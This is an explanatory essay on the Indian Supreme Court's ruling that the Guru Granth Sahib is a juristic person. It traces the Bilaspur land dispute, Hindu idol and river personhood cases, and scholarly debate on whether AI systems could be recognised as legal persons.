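# The Guru Granth Sahib as a Juristic Person and the Argument for Legal Personhood for AI

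## Why did India's Supreme Court hold a scripture to be a legal person?

The Guru Granth Sahib is the scripture of Sikhism. Guru Arjan, the fifth of the religion's ten human Gurus, compiled it and installed it in the new temple at Amritsar in 1604. Sikhs hold that the tenth, Guru Gobind Singh, ended the line of human Gurus just before he died in 1708 and told his followers to take the book as their Guru. They revere it as a living Guru. In a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, the book lies on a cot under an awning, and worshippers kneel and leave offerings before it.

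A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, while legal persons that are not human, such as companies, are juristic persons. On 29 March 2000, the Supreme Court of India held in *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar Vs. Shri Som Nath Dass & Ors* that the Guru Granth Sahib is a juristic person. Justice A. P. Misra (2000) gave the judgment for himself and Justice M. Jagannadha Rao.

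The case was about an endowment, which is property that someone gives permanently for a religious or charitable purpose. Once the donor has given it away, somebody or something else has to own it. Indian courts already treated consecrated Hindu idols as owners that act through a human manager. The case raised the new question of whether a book could also be an owner, and people who think the law could recognise AI systems as persons now cite the court's ruling.

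### The land at Bilaspur

In 1960, fifty-six people from Bilaspur, in the Patiala district of Punjab, and nearby villages asked the state government to declare a building in Bilaspur and its attached farmland a Sikh gurdwara. They applied under the Sikh Gurdwaras Act of 1925, which Punjab had passed because people entrusted with Sikh shrines were mismanaging them or taking them over.

Som Dass and his relatives, who were in possession of the property, objected. They were Udasis, members of an order that goes back to a son of the first Guru and is somewhere between Sikhism and Hinduism. They said the place was an Udasi establishment that they had inherited in shares from their forefathers. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), the body that manages Sikh shrines, replied that the scripture was the only object of worship there and the sole owner of the property.

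Each side could cite the land registers. In 1904 they listed the family's ancestors as owners. In April 1921 the ruler of Patiala, then a princely state, ordered that land belonging to a religious establishment should no longer be registered in the name of the man who ran it. Some villagers then told the revenue office that their forefathers had given this land in the name of the Guru Granth Sahib to provide travellers with food and shelter, and that the family had neglected the travellers and registered the land as its own. The ancestors appeared and admitted that they had paid nothing for the land and that it was meant for travellers. They said they could not look after any because they were living in another village, in British territory. The revenue officer removed their names and registered the land to "Guru Granth Sahib Barajman Dharamshala Deh", which roughly means the Guru Granth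 Sahib present in the village rest-house.

It is hard to tell from the judgment when this happened. Misra dated one entry to 1920 and a second to 1926, and later wrote that the change was made in 1928. The 1920 date can't be right, because it falls before the order that prompted the inquiry. The Indian calendar year he cited for that entry, 1985, corresponds to 1928.

The tribunal that heard disputes under the 1925 Act found for the SGPC in 1978, relying mainly on those entries. The family's lawyer, T. S. Mangat, did not challenge the name in the ownership column until the appeal. He then argued that the entries were void because the scripture named there was a book and could not own anything. If he was right, the revenue officer had transferred the land to nobody and the family still held its old title.

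### The High Court divides

Between 1983 and 1985, three judges gave opinions on whether the Guru Granth Sahib is a juristic person, and two of them concluded that it is not. The Punjab and Haryana High Court's *Som Dass and others v. The Shiromani Gurdwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar* (1986) collects their opinions.

K. S. Tiwana concluded that the Guru Granth Sahib was a juristic person. He relied on Sikh practice, on histories of Gobind Singh's last days, and on older cases in which donors had given land to the scripture by name. He also noted that the declaration used in the 1925 Act to settle whether someone is a Sikh includes the words "I believe in the Guru Granth Sahib", so the legislature itself had called the book "Guru". But he limited legal personhood to copies that the public worships in a gurdwara, which excludes those at a printer's, in a bookshop or in a private house.

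M. M. Punchhi thought his colleague was deriving law from history, and that the history was doubtful. The earliest source he could find for the full hymn in which Gobind Singh names the book as Guru was a work published in 1973. He wanted five or seven judges to consider the question before anyone gave it "judicial clearance".

D. S. Tewatia, whom the court brought in to break the tie, had no such doubts about the history. He accepted that Sikhs treat the book as their Guru, but he didn't think this made it an owner. He reasoned that a juristic person can act only through a human being, so law or custom must provide a manager before one can exist. The 1925 Act provided a committee to manage the gurdwara but no manager for the book, as the SGPC's own lawyer conceded. In Tewatia's view, property given to something with no manager belongs to no one.

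The case then went back for a decision on the land itself, and the family won that too.

### From "the law can" to "the law should"

Misra began by defining a juristic person as something the law recognises as a person although it otherwise is not one. He also pointed out that the law has not always recognised humans as persons. Roman law treated slaves as things, and before the Civil War many American states left free Black people with no legal rights.

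Misra took definitions from two textbook writers. John Salmond, a New Zealand jurist, used "legal person" more narrowly, to mean what Misra called a juristic person, and defined it as any subject-matter other than a human being "to which the law attributes personality". Salmond wrote that such persons are arbitrary creations of the law, so there is no limit to the kinds the law can create. The kinds he identified across legal systems were corporations, institutions (such as churches, hospitals and libraries) and funds devoted to a special use.

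George Paton, an Australian, defined legal persons as all entities capable of being "right-and-duty-bearing units", and he explained how this works for an idol, which cannot sign a contract or go to court. The law recognises a human agent, and whatever the agent does in that role, within the limits the law sets, counts as the idol's act. A contract the agent signs for the idol therefore binds the idol and not the agent.

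On Salmond's account, the law plainly *can* make a book a legal person, since it could do the same for a library. The two definitions don't help decide whether it *should*, and to decide that Misra turned to what he called the needs and faith of society.

His argument, put in order, is roughly as follows. Sikhs believe that the book is their Guru, and this belief moves them to give property in its name, for gurdwaras and for feeding the poor, intending to give it up for good. The people who look after the property are then tempted to keep it for themselves, which the villagers said had happened at Bilaspur. If the property has an owner distinct from those people, they may use it only for that owner's purposes. A court cannot examine whether the Sikhs' belief is correct. It has to accept as a fact that they hold the belief, and this was not in doubt.

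The line that people quote from this passage, that a juristic person "is not roped in any defined circle", is mostly a remark about history. Companies, cooperative societies and public trusts all became juristic persons as people came to need them, so the list is not closed. But Misra did attach conditions. He wrote that an endowed thing gains the status when "it is recognised by the society as such", and that an idol or scripture also needs a public installation. He did not need to say how much of society must recognise it, because in this case an entire religion agreed on the standing of its own Guru.

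### Five objections

Misra first answered the most lawyerly objection, Tewatia's point about the missing manager. An endowment or a juristic person can exist without an appointed manager. If the donor named none, the trustees or a court can appoint one, and if necessary the court will manage the property itself rather than let the trust fail. Tewatia might have replied that he was asking for a law or custom that provides for a manager, not for an actual appointment. But if the courts have a general power to supply one, then the law does provide for it, for books as much as for anything else. At Bilaspur the revenue officer had noted that the choice of a manager was pending before another Patiala authority, so the post was merely vacant.

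The second objection was that one institution could not contain two juristic persons. Punjab's courts had already held that a gurdwara is a juristic person, and a 1928 Lahore decision had refused to recognise both an idol and its temple as juristic persons. Misra answered first that the gurdwara and the scripture are a single person, because a building is a gurdwara only by virtue of the scripture inside it and the two form "one integrated whole". He also answered that two persons would be acceptable, since the Supreme Court had in 1999 accepted two deities in the same precincts as separate persons. Either answer is enough to meet the objection, though the two are in tension. Misra credited the first answer to Tiwana, who had not gone as far. Tiwana thought that a donor could choose between the gurdwara and the scripture, and that property given to one must then be kept separate from property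 given to the other.

Misra said that not every copy of the Guru Granth Sahib is a juristic person, just as not every idol is. An idol becomes one only after people have consecrated it and installed it in a public place, and a copy of the Guru Granth Sahib becomes one only "through its installation in a gurdwara" or another recognised public place. This is Tiwana's limit, and it is now the rule. It does not fully address Punchhi's worry about every *publicly worshipped* copy, however briefly it stayed somewhere and even if it stood under an awning in the open air. There may be a great many such juristic persons under the Court's rule, and Misra did not discuss whether they are many persons or one Guru in many places.

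The rule also raises the awkward question of whether a copy was ever publicly installed in the building at Bilaspur. In 1965 the tribunal had found that the family used the place as a house and that it contained no object of worship. That finding helped the SGPC at the time, because it meant that the family held no hereditary religious office and had no standing to dispute that the place was a gurdwara. Punchhi reviewed the witnesses' evidence in 1986. One of the SGPC's two witnesses placed the gurdwara in a single room on the ground floor, the other said that the book was kept in an upstairs room, and the family's witnesses said that there was no upstairs room. Punchhi concluded that there was no reliable evidence of public worship there. Tiwana had reached the opposite conclusion, mostly because the family's ancestors had not contradicted the villagers in the 1920s. Misra adopted Tiwana's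 reasons and did not mention Punchhi's finding.

The family also argued that if this holy book could be a person, so could the Bible, the Quran, the Bhagavad Gita or the Ramayana. Misra replied that the Guru Granth Sahib is sacred like those books, but that Sikhs also revere it in the gurdwara as a Guru, and the followers of the other books have no matching belief. The book therefore got its legal status from its role as Guru and the practice of giving property to it, not from its sacredness. This reading of Sikh practice seems right, and it makes the holding narrower than a rule that scriptures can be persons.

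The last objection was that Sikhs reject idol worship, so their scripture could not have the legal personhood that courts had recognised in idols. Misra disagreed, reasoning that the scripture has to qualify on its own and does not need to resemble an idol. When the tenth Guru made the book his successor, he was replacing a Guru, which is not idolatry. Misra wrote that the book "cannot be equated with an idol", although the followers of each religion give their own object the same reverence. The Tribune's *Guru Granth Sahib a ‘juristic person’* (2000) gave some readers the opposite impression at the time by quoting the Court as holding that the book *can* be equated with one. The judgment still relied heavily on the law of idols, from which it took the requirement of public installation and the idea of a manager who acts as a guardian does for a child.

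### Two weak supports

The 1984 Supreme Court case that A. P. Misra cited as precedent did not hold the scripture to be a juristic entity, though he called it "a direct ruling of this Court on the crucial point". In that case, *Pritam Dass Mahant vs Shiromani Gurdwara Prabandhak*, Ranganath Misra (1984), a different judge with the same surname, had to decide whether an establishment in another village was a Sikh gurdwara or an Udasi institution. His judgment never uses the word "juristic". The passages that A. P. Misra quoted from it explain how the office of Guru passed to the book, and why there can be no gurdwara without the book and a congregation that worships it. They do not discuss who can own land.

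The SGPC lost that case, too. People read the Guru Granth Sahib at the establishment, but the site also had memorial tombs and an idol of the Udasi founder, and Ranganath Misra held that the reading did not support the claim that the place was a gurdwara. In 1985, Tewatia treated this judgment as settling the book's standing as Guru, but still held that the book was not a juristic person. He could hardly have done so if the Supreme Court had just ruled that it was.

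The other support is a case about the Shahid Ganj mosque in Lahore. According to A. P. Misra, the Lahore High Court held that a mosque is a juristic person and the Privy Council, the court in London that then heard final appeals from British India, "confirmed the said judgment". The Privy Council did confirm the result, but it came close to rejecting the view that a mosque is a juristic person.

Sikhs had held the Shahid Ganj mosque since about 1762, and its Sikh custodians demolished it, or let others do so, one night in July 1935. Eighteen plaintiffs then sued the SGPC, and the first was the mosque itself. Muslims had lost possession so long ago that the time limit for recovering the property had run out. The plaintiffs hoped the limit would not apply if the mosque was an owner rather than a piece of property. In *Masjid Shahid Ganj Mosque vs Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak*, Sir George Rankin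 (1940) rejected this argument and dismissed the appeal. He held that mosques could not sue or be sued as artificial persons in the courts of British India, but wrote that the judges "reserve their opinion" on whether a mosque could be a juristic person for any purpose.

A. P. Misra quoted Rankin's description of some earlier Punjab cases, which "so far as they go" supported treating a mosque as a person, but he left out Rankin's refusal, in the next paragraph, to endorse those cases. Rankin had also warned that the special law of Hindu idols gives "no general licence" for inventing fictitious persons. Punchhi had quoted that warning in 1983 to support the opposite conclusion to Misra's.

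The holding is still good law without the two cases. The Supreme Court of India does not need the Privy Council's approval, and it had genuine precedents for treating Hindu idols and monasteries as owners of endowed property. But the 2000 decision was a new step, based on the Court's own argument about need and faith. Citing it as the last in a settled line of cases that already included a scripture and a mosque repeats a mistake.

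### What the Court decided about the land

Because the scripture could own property, the main ground for disregarding the entries no longer applied. Misra saw no use in sending such an old case back to the High Court. He held that the entries had stood for decades without an objection, and that the family's ancestors had only ever held the land in trust for the benefit of travellers. They could not make it their own, because an endowment does not revert even to the person who gave it. The Court allowed the SGPC's appeal and restored the tribunal's orders, and the family lost its claim to the building and to all 115 bighas and 12 biswas of land.

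That reasoning about the trust might have been enough to defeat the family without a ruling on whether the scripture was a legal person. In 1969 a High Court judge had avoided the same question by letting the gurdwara sue in its own name. In this case, however, the register named the scripture, and both sides had argued on that basis. The dispute was only about property, and the SGPC argued that the Guru Granth Sahib could hold property, sue and be sued. Nobody asked the Court whether the scripture could commit a wrong, or whether it had any rights unconnected with what its followers had given it, and the Court did not address either question.

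## How does Indian law treat idols, temples and rivers as persons, and where does it stop?

The law of idols, which Misra drew on in 2000, grew out of ordinary disputes about land, rent and family temples. If a farmer gives a field to the deity of his village temple, for example, the idol's human manager, called a shebait, takes charge of it.

### A field given to a deity

The idol now owns the field. The farmer has given it up for good, and the shebait doesn't acquire it, although he does nearly everything an owner would. He lets the land, collects the rent and spends the money on worship. Judges in British India said that an idol owns property only "in an ideal sense".

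If a neighbour occupies a deity's field, the shebait, who manages the deity's property, normally sues. Subba Rao (1967), in *Bishwanath And Anr vs Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji & Ors*, recalled a 1904 case in which the Privy Council placed the right to sue in the shebait, "not in the idol". That shebait had been a minor when he could first have sued and had only recently come of age, so the judges gave him the extra time the law allows in such cases, and the deity's claim survived.

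India exempts most farm income, so a deity's field is rarely taxed. But if the shebait builds shops on it, the rent may be taxable, and the deity is the taxpayer. Ramaswami (1969) settled this in *Yogendra Nath Naskar vs Commissioner Of Income-Tax, Calcutta*, a case about a man who had left property to two deities in 1899 and named his adopted sons as shebaits. For years the tax office assessed the sons as trustees, until they successfully objected that there was no trust. The office then assessed the deities as "individuals" and sent the demand through the sons. The family argued that an individual has to be a human being. Ramaswami saw no reason to read the word so narrowly, since a deity that could own property, collect rent and defend its title in court could also pay tax.

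If the shebait sells the field, the sale binds the idol only if it was necessary or for the idol's benefit. In the *Bishwanath* case, the manager of a temple in Kanpur sold the idol's house in 1942 for 10,000 rupees. The lower courts found that the price was too low and that the sale did not benefit the idol. The manager did nothing to recover the house, so a worshipper who had helped him run the temple sued in the idol's name. The buyer objected that only a shebait could do that.

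Subba Rao rejected the objection for practical reasons. A shebait who has sold the idol's property seldom sues to undo his own sale, and if worshippers had to get him removed first, the idol might suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. When its guardian leaves it "in the lurch", someone with an interest in its worship may sue on its behalf. The court gave the idol its house back on condition that the worshipper returned the 10,000 rupees, and it made the buyer pay for the years he had occupied the house.

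Idol personhood is most useful in cases like this. The worshipper didn't own the house and had no contract with anyone, but he could sue on the idol's behalf because the idol, not the manager, owned the house.

### The idol or the donor's purpose

This owner's identity is less clear. One view is that the owner is the idol itself, meaning the consecrated image or the god present in it. The other is that the law protects the donor's religious purpose, which the idol represents.

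The Supreme Court of India relied on the second answer in *Deoki Nandan vs Murlidhar* (1956), where it had to decide whether a village temple was open to all Hindus or only to the founder's family. Justice Venkatarama Ayyar cited old Sanskrit commentators who argued that gods own land only figuratively, since they do not use it as they wish or act to protect it. He reasoned that the true beneficiaries of a gift to an idol are therefore the worshippers, not God, so the court had to ask which worshippers the founder had in mind. The founder had no children, and he had put the temple under a committee of four, two of them unrelated to him. Ayyar concluded that he meant it for the public.

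In the 1969 tax case, Ramaswami went further and called it "an exploded theory" that the image itself becomes a legal person when priests consecrate it. He wrote that "neither God nor any supernatural being could be a person in law". In his view, the legal person is the idol as the embodiment of the donor's spiritual purpose. He took this from B. K. Mukherjea, a former chief justice who wrote the standard book on Hindu endowments. Mukherjea found it hard to say that a bare purpose owns land, but saw no difficulty in saying that a material object symbolising the purpose owns it.

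Other judges have talked as if the idol had wishes of its own. In 1925 the Privy Council heard a family quarrel over whether one custodian could move an idol to his own house. It said that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected", and sent the case back so that a disinterested person could represent the idol. The Caravan's *False Idols* (2018), a hostile history of the doctrine, argues that this decision turned a convenient fiction into a being with preferences, and that the judges had applied English company law to a religion they barely understood.

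The purpose reading seems better. It explains why a shebait has to spend the rent in a particular way, and under it a court doesn't have to decide whether a god is present in a piece of stone. But it has never fully replaced the other reading, partly because an idol's interests are much easier to argue about than a dead donor's intentions.

Institutions with no idol at their centre, such as many mutts, or Hindu monasteries, can also be legal persons. Ramaswami quoted an 1887 case about a temple at Dakor, in which two Bombay judges explained that Hindu law recognises "juridical persons called foundations". A founder creates one by stating a religious or charitable purpose and endowing it, without the trust that English law would require. A mutt can own property on this basis, with its head acting for it. Donors can also endow a temple directly, although the property of a temple with an idol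 normally belongs to the idol.

### Can the land itself be a person?

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born on a particular plot in Ayodhya, in northern India. A mosque stood there from the sixteenth century until a Hindu mob demolished it in 1992. In 1989, a retired judge sued for the site as the "next friend", or representative, of two plaintiffs, the deity Bhagwan Sri Ram Virajman and the birthplace itself, Asthan Sri Ram Janam Bhumi.

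Suing in the name of the land as well as the god could have made a large difference. In the farmer's example, the idol owns the field, so a rival can still try to show that he bought the field or acquired it by long possession. If the field is itself a person, a rival cannot acquire it. The plaintiffs in the Shahid Ganj case had hoped for a similar advantage when they made the mosque a party in the 1930s. In 2010 Justice D. V. Sharma of the Allahabad High Court accepted the argument for Ayodhya and found that the whole disputed site was a juristic person.

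The Supreme Court of India (2019) disagreed in *M Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das*. No party disputed that the deity, represented by the idols at the site, was a legal person, but the Court held that the land was not. Satya Prakash, reporting in The Tribune, quotes the judges as saying that rival religious claims to property are inevitable in India, and that courts cannot reduce title to "a question of which community's faith is stronger".

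Elsewhere in the judgment, the same judges were willing to accept faith as a fact. A lawyer on the Hindu side had argued that the building was never a valid mosque because it lacked features that Islamic texts require. The Court refused to examine the theology and took the belief of the people who prayed there as sufficient. Misra had treated Sikh belief in much the same way. But in 2019 the Court would not let one community's belief make the disputed land a legal person that owned itself, which would have defeated everyone else's claim.

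This raises some difficulty for Misra's phrase about a thing becoming a juristic person when "society" recognises it. Nobody at Bilaspur doubted what the scripture meant to Sikhs, but at Ayodhya two communities held incompatible beliefs about the same ground. The ruling on the land did not harm the Hindu side, because the Court upheld the deity's claim and gave the site to a trust that the government was to set up for a temple.

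Jaivir Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues from the case that awarding personhood to an idol means awarding rights to the community behind it. This does little harm in a dispute within one community, as in *Bishwanath*, since the idol's property stays with the people who worship it. But when two communities want the same site, a court that empowers the idol empowers one of them against the other. Singh calls the resulting property right a positional good, something people value partly because others do not have it.

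Singh's argument fits the older cases. Ayyar had already said that the worshippers are the true beneficiaries, and at Bilaspur the SGPC fought a family of Udasis for the land in the scripture's name. The argument means that a judge who recognises a new juristic person should ask who will speak for it, and against whom, but it doesn't show that the fiction is useless.

### No constitutional rights, and no person without an idol

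The deity's rights discussed so far all concern property. In 2018 the Supreme Court considered whether the Sabarimala temple in Kerala could bar women between the ages of ten and fifty. The temple's defenders justified the ban by saying that its deity, Ayyappan, is a perpetual celibate there. J. Sai Deepak, a lawyer for a group of devotees, argued that Ayyappan himself also had constitutional rights, including privacy and the freedom to follow his own religious path. The wording of the constitution partly supported him, because it grants freedom of religion to "all persons".

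Justice D. Y. Chandrachud answered that Ayyappan might be a juristic person for certain limited purposes, but it did not follow that he had constitutional rights. He added that even if Ayyappan had a right to religious freedom, it could not override the women's right to enter. The other four judges did not engage with the argument, including Justice Indu Malhotra, who would have kept the ban. The majority struck the ban down, and the Court later opened a review of the decision. The refusal to extend constitutional rights to the deity therefore rests on a few paragraphs by one judge, but they are sensible. Ramaswami had read "individual" in a tax statute to include a deity because the deity already had income and property. Owning a temple does not similarly imply having a private life, and anyone who wants a juristic person to have a further right has to argue for it separately.

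The other limit concerns when a deity begins to exist in law. *Where Idol Was Never Installed, No Juristic Person Came Into Existence* (Upasna Agrawal, August 2026) describes an Allahabad High Court case in which a deed of gift provided for an idol to be installed on the land, but nobody ever installed one. The court held that there was therefore no juristic person, and that devotion to the deity did not entitle the devotees to sue on its behalf. Subba Rao's worshipper, by contrast, could speak for an idol that already existed.

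Misra's rule for copies of the Guru Granth Sahib works in the same way, but the result is slightly at odds with the purpose reading. If the donor's purpose is what matters, it is unclear why personhood should begin only once there is a statue. In 1910 the Calcutta judge Lawrence Jenkins called the establishment of an image "merely the mode" of carrying out a pious purpose. Mukherjea's version avoids the problem because he holds that the purpose needs a material object to represent it. There is also a practical case for the rule. People can witness a public installation, and without some such event anyone could claim to represent a deity that nobody had established.

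### From temples to rivers

In March 2017 the Uttarakhand High Court applied this law to rivers, which had no donor and no temple. The case, *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand and Ors*, had started with encroachments on government land and a long-delayed management board for the Ganga, or Ganges. Justices Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh declared the Ganga, the Yamuna and all their tributaries and streams to be legal persons, with the rights, duties and liabilities "of a living person".

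They relied heavily on the scripture case. Sharma, who wrote the judgment, quoted three of Misra's paragraphs, then repeated several of Misra's sentences as his own reasoning, including the one about "subserving the needs and faith of the society". From these he concluded that the rivers had to be persons "to protect the recognition and the faith of society". He also cited three cases about Hindu idols or deities and the constitution's environmental provisions, but he used Misra's language about need and faith to extend personhood from idols to rivers.

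Sharma applied that language to the Ganga without the conditions attached to it. Misra was explaining how something that receives an endowment can own it, and he required a public installation. Nobody had endowed the Ganga or installed it anywhere. One of the idol cases Sharma quoted explains that some images are products of nature and need no consecration. This might have helped him, but he never made the connection. He took a legal device for keeping managers honest about donated property and used it to deal with sewage, mining and two state governments that would not cooperate.

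The rivers also needed a shebait, so the court named three guardians: the director of Namami Gange, the national programme for cleaning the Ganga; Uttarakhand's chief secretary, its top civil servant; and its advocate general, its top lawyer. A few paragraphs earlier in the judgment, the court had accused the state of "non-governance" over the river. *Rivers, Rights, and Religion* (Monishaa Suresh, 2025) points out that the Ganga also flows through four other states. The court named no officials from those states as guardians.

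Ten days later the same court extended legal personhood to Himalayan glaciers, lakes, forests, meadows and the air. In *Will giving the Himalayas the same rights as people protect their future?*, O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones (2017) worried that these new persons had no institutions to support them. It was also unclear how much backing or independence their official guardians would get. They thought people might become less willing to protect nature if they had to compete with it in court for water or grazing.

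The state government appealed, fearing that it would have to pay for damage the rivers caused. On 7 July 2017 two judges of the Supreme Court of India, one of them Chandrachud, suspended the ruling on the rivers. The most famous Indian example of a river with rights had been in force for less than four months. Suresh writes that the Court cited problems of enforceability, but its two-sentence order in *The State of Uttarakhand & Ors. v. Mohd. Salim & Ors* (2017) gives no reasons. The order therefore doesn't decide that a river cannot be a person.

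### A narrower river, and a statute

The Madras High Court tried something more modest in July 2026. Sivanupandian had challenged an order evicting him from a hall near the Tamirabarani, a river in Tamil Nadu that supplies drinking water to a very large population. *A river became a deity and a person between two hearings* (S. Subramaniam and Singhal) reports that the judges doubted his petition was admissible but took up what they had learned about the river. Mourners who perform rites for the dead on its banks leave clothes, slippers and other belongings in the water. Down To Earth's *Tamil Nadu's Tamirabharani or Porunai river is now a legal person* reports that the court had evidence of ninety tonnes of clothes and two tonnes of ash, among other waste.

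In the Madras High Court's *Sivanupandian v. District Collector* (2026), Justices G. R. Swaminathan and B. Pugalendhi recognised the river as a person because Hindus worship it as a deity, but only for the purpose of its right not to be polluted. This limit avoids most of the trouble in Uttarakhand, where judges had given two rivers all the rights and liabilities of a living person without saying what those were.

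It is less clear what personhood added. Two weeks earlier the same judges had already declared that nobody had a right to pollute a water body, even in the name of religion, and had referred to the state's public health law. Subramaniam and Singhal think the purpose was largely expressive, because devotees who would ignore a regulation might hesitate to dirty a goddess. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and testing it will take some years of tracking water quality. According to Bar and Bench's *Madras HC declares Thamirabarani river a legal person*, the court banned all immersion and dumping except of ashes. Ash also pollutes, so the river's one right is limited where its worshippers' practice requires it.

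In the same month as the Uttarakhand ruling, New Zealand's parliament passed a statute that made the Whanganui River a legal person, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the region. The statute also created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act in the river's name. Two people hold it together, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the government. Legislators could decide who would speak for the river and how to pay for the work before anyone had to go to court. The judges in Uttarakhand could only give the role to three officials who already had other duties, and the state that employed those officials promptly appealed.

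## Do these cases show that an AI system could be a legal person?

Indian law is useful to people who think an AI system could be a legal person, because an idol or a book seems such an unlikely candidate. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Courts have recognised legal persons that have no mind, no will and no power to act for themselves, such as a Hindu idol or the Guru Granth Sahib.
2. The law therefore does not require a legal person to have any of these.
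3. So a court or legislature could recognise an AI system as a legal person, even if the system has none of them either.

The conclusion is only about what the law can do, so someone can accept it and still think that recognising an AI system as a legal person would be a mistake.

The cases show that a thing can be a legal person without a mind, but it doesn't quite follow that an AI system could be one. An AI system might lack something else that idols and scriptures have, such as the public installation and social recognition that Misra required. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the law sets no conditions that an AI system would fail, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

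Writers on AI usually illustrate the first step with idols, temples or rivers. The Guru Granth Sahib case would illustrate it at least as well, but they seldom mention it by name.

### From the deity at Ayodhya to an AI inventor

In *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a ‘juridical person’* (2024), Prabuddha Ganguli, a patent consultant in Mumbai, uses the Indian cases to solve a problem in patent law. The problem arose when Stephen Thaler applied in 2018 for patents on a food container and a device for attracting attention. Thaler said that DABUS, an AI system he had built, had invented both without human help. He named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents for himself as its owner.

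The European Patent Office and courts in Britain, Germany, Australia and the United States refused to accept a machine as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications. India's patent office objected in 2021 that DABUS was not a person under the Patents Act, and the application was still pending in March 2024.

Ganguli proposes making AI systems legal persons. He starts from the 2019 Ayodhya judgment, in which the Supreme Court accepted the deity Ram as a juristic person although there was no deed of gift, no shebait (human manager) and no temple building. He adds three older cases holding that an idol can own property, sue and pay tax through its manager. He also takes from the Ayodhya judgment Salmond's point that the rights of artificial persons ultimately serve human interests. Since AI systems now produce much economically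 valuable work, he thinks people would benefit from recognising them as persons too.

The rest of his argument is about the wording of the Patents Act, which defines "person" to include the government without specifying that a person must be human. Ganguli reasons that if a court treated an AI system as a juristic person, the system could be the "true and first inventor" and apply for the patent itself, alone or with a human partner. He accepts that India would then have to revisit its rules on what applicants must disclose and what counts as an inventive step. As an alternative, he suggests a scheme designed specifically for AI inventions.

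Ganguli mentions that the Court had to decide whether the land at Ayodhya could also be a legal person, but he leaves out that the Court decided it could not. This is a serious omission, because the judges were considering a new kind of legal person and rejected it. He does report the Court's view that a juristic person's rights depend on the reason for recognising it. But courts recognised idols to protect property that people had given for worship, which is no reason to treat anything as an inventor.

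Being a juristic person would not have made DABUS an inventor in Germany, Australia or the United States. Companies are legal persons in all three countries and own many patents, but the courts held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The Indian Act may be less restrictive, as Ganguli says, but he would still have to show that a juristic person can invent.

### Whatever the law declares

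Ganguli assumes that a court that can recognise a deity can also recognise an AI system. Others say outright that the law can recognise anything. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), Visa Kurki quotes David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, who wrote in 2021 that the answer to whether AI can be a legal person is "unequivocally 'yes'". In their view, a head of state, a legislature or a court only has to decide, for whatever reason, that a particular AI has the status, regardless of what the AI is like.

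Kurki calls this the anything-goes view. It dates back at least to Salmond, the jurist Misra relied on, who thought the law could attribute personality even to "a purely imaginary being".

Simon Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, also thinks there is "little question" that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality. He points out that most juristic persons are groups of human beings, but that the exceptions include temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador. He reviews the main theories of why companies are persons and finds that the practice of courts and legislatures best fits the theory that companies are persons because a legal system chooses to treat them that way. This theory would not exclude AI systems.

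Existing law may even offer a route. Chesterman describes a proposal by Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, in which someone sets up a limited liability company, adds an AI system as a member and then resigns, leaving the company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this requires a "somewhat tortured" reading of American company law.

Chesterman thinks it is harder to decide whether states *should* recognise AI systems as legal persons. People usually want this recognition so that there is someone to blame when an AI system causes harm, or someone to reward when it produces something valuable. He thinks people often overstate the gaps in existing liability law, and that companies would be tempted to shift their risks onto the new electronic persons. An AI system also couldn't pay damages unless it owned something. If a central fund paid instead, this would be much like compulsory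 insurance, and calling the system a person would add nothing. He concludes that the usual arguments show that most legal systems could create such persons, but not that they should.

It also matters which authority would make an AI system a legal person. A survey of fifty-three American decisions, going back to 1809, found thirty-two different reasons that judges gave when deciding whether an artificial entity was a legal person. The most common, given in 47 per cent of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. In 40 per cent, judges relied on the entity's ability to sue and be sued, which is circular, since that ability is normally a result of being a legal person. In 15 per cent, they thought a statute covered the entity without naming it.

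These figures partly support the argument from idols, because American courts do not seem to require a mind either. Autonomy came up in only one decision (2 per cent), and the judges hardly ever asked about intelligence or awareness. But the courts do tend to look for a statute, and some also asked whether the entity was made up of human beings, which is true of a company but not of an AI system.

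The survey's conclusion that existing law prevents courts from recognising AI systems as persons seems too strong. A count of the reasons judges have given is good evidence of what they are likely to do, but it doesn't show that they lack the power to do otherwise. In India, at least, a court recognised the Guru Granth Sahib as a juristic person in 2000, although no statute had declared it one.

### Kurki's objection

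Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, rejects the view that the law can make anything a legal person. He asks whether it could do so for a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. A legislature could pass a statute saying that the sip is a legal person, but it is hard to understand what the statute would mean. If that's right, there are some limits on what can be a legal person, and a legislature can't remove them by statute.

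Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, had already identified two arguments for the anything-goes view. One, which he calls the deference argument, holds that legal authorities decide which things are legal persons, so scholars should accept whatever the authorities say. He gives the example of the Uttarakhand rivers ruling, in which the court said that a juristic person "may be any entity". The passage he quotes ends with the sentence about the "needs and faith of the society" that Justice Sharma had taken from Misra, so the scripture case has entered this debate without anyone mentioning it.

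Kurki replies that a judge has to work out what the law requires, and so may have to reason as if the law's claims about the world were true, but a theorist explaining the same law is free to reject those claims. He imagines a country whose corrupt rulers set up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster. They say that it is a god, that it deserves tax breaks and government money, and that they are its representatives. A judge there might have to apply the monster's tax exemption, but anyone else can see that the monster does not exist and that the rulers are using it to enrich themselves.

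Real statutes raise the same issue. A Virginia law gives small delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Gunkel reads this as a legislature giving rights to robots. Kurki thinks it is probably shorthand that saves legislators from repeating the rules for pedestrians. Kurki's reading is much more plausible, because the same code also refers to the rights of bicycles, and if a driver crushes a delivery robot, the compensation presumably goes to its owner. The wording of a statute therefore can't always settle whether it gives robots rights.

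The other argument, which Kurki calls the corporate argument, is that if the law can treat a company, which is invisible and intangible, as a person, it can surely treat almost anything as one. People add ships and Hindu idols as examples to make the point more vivid.

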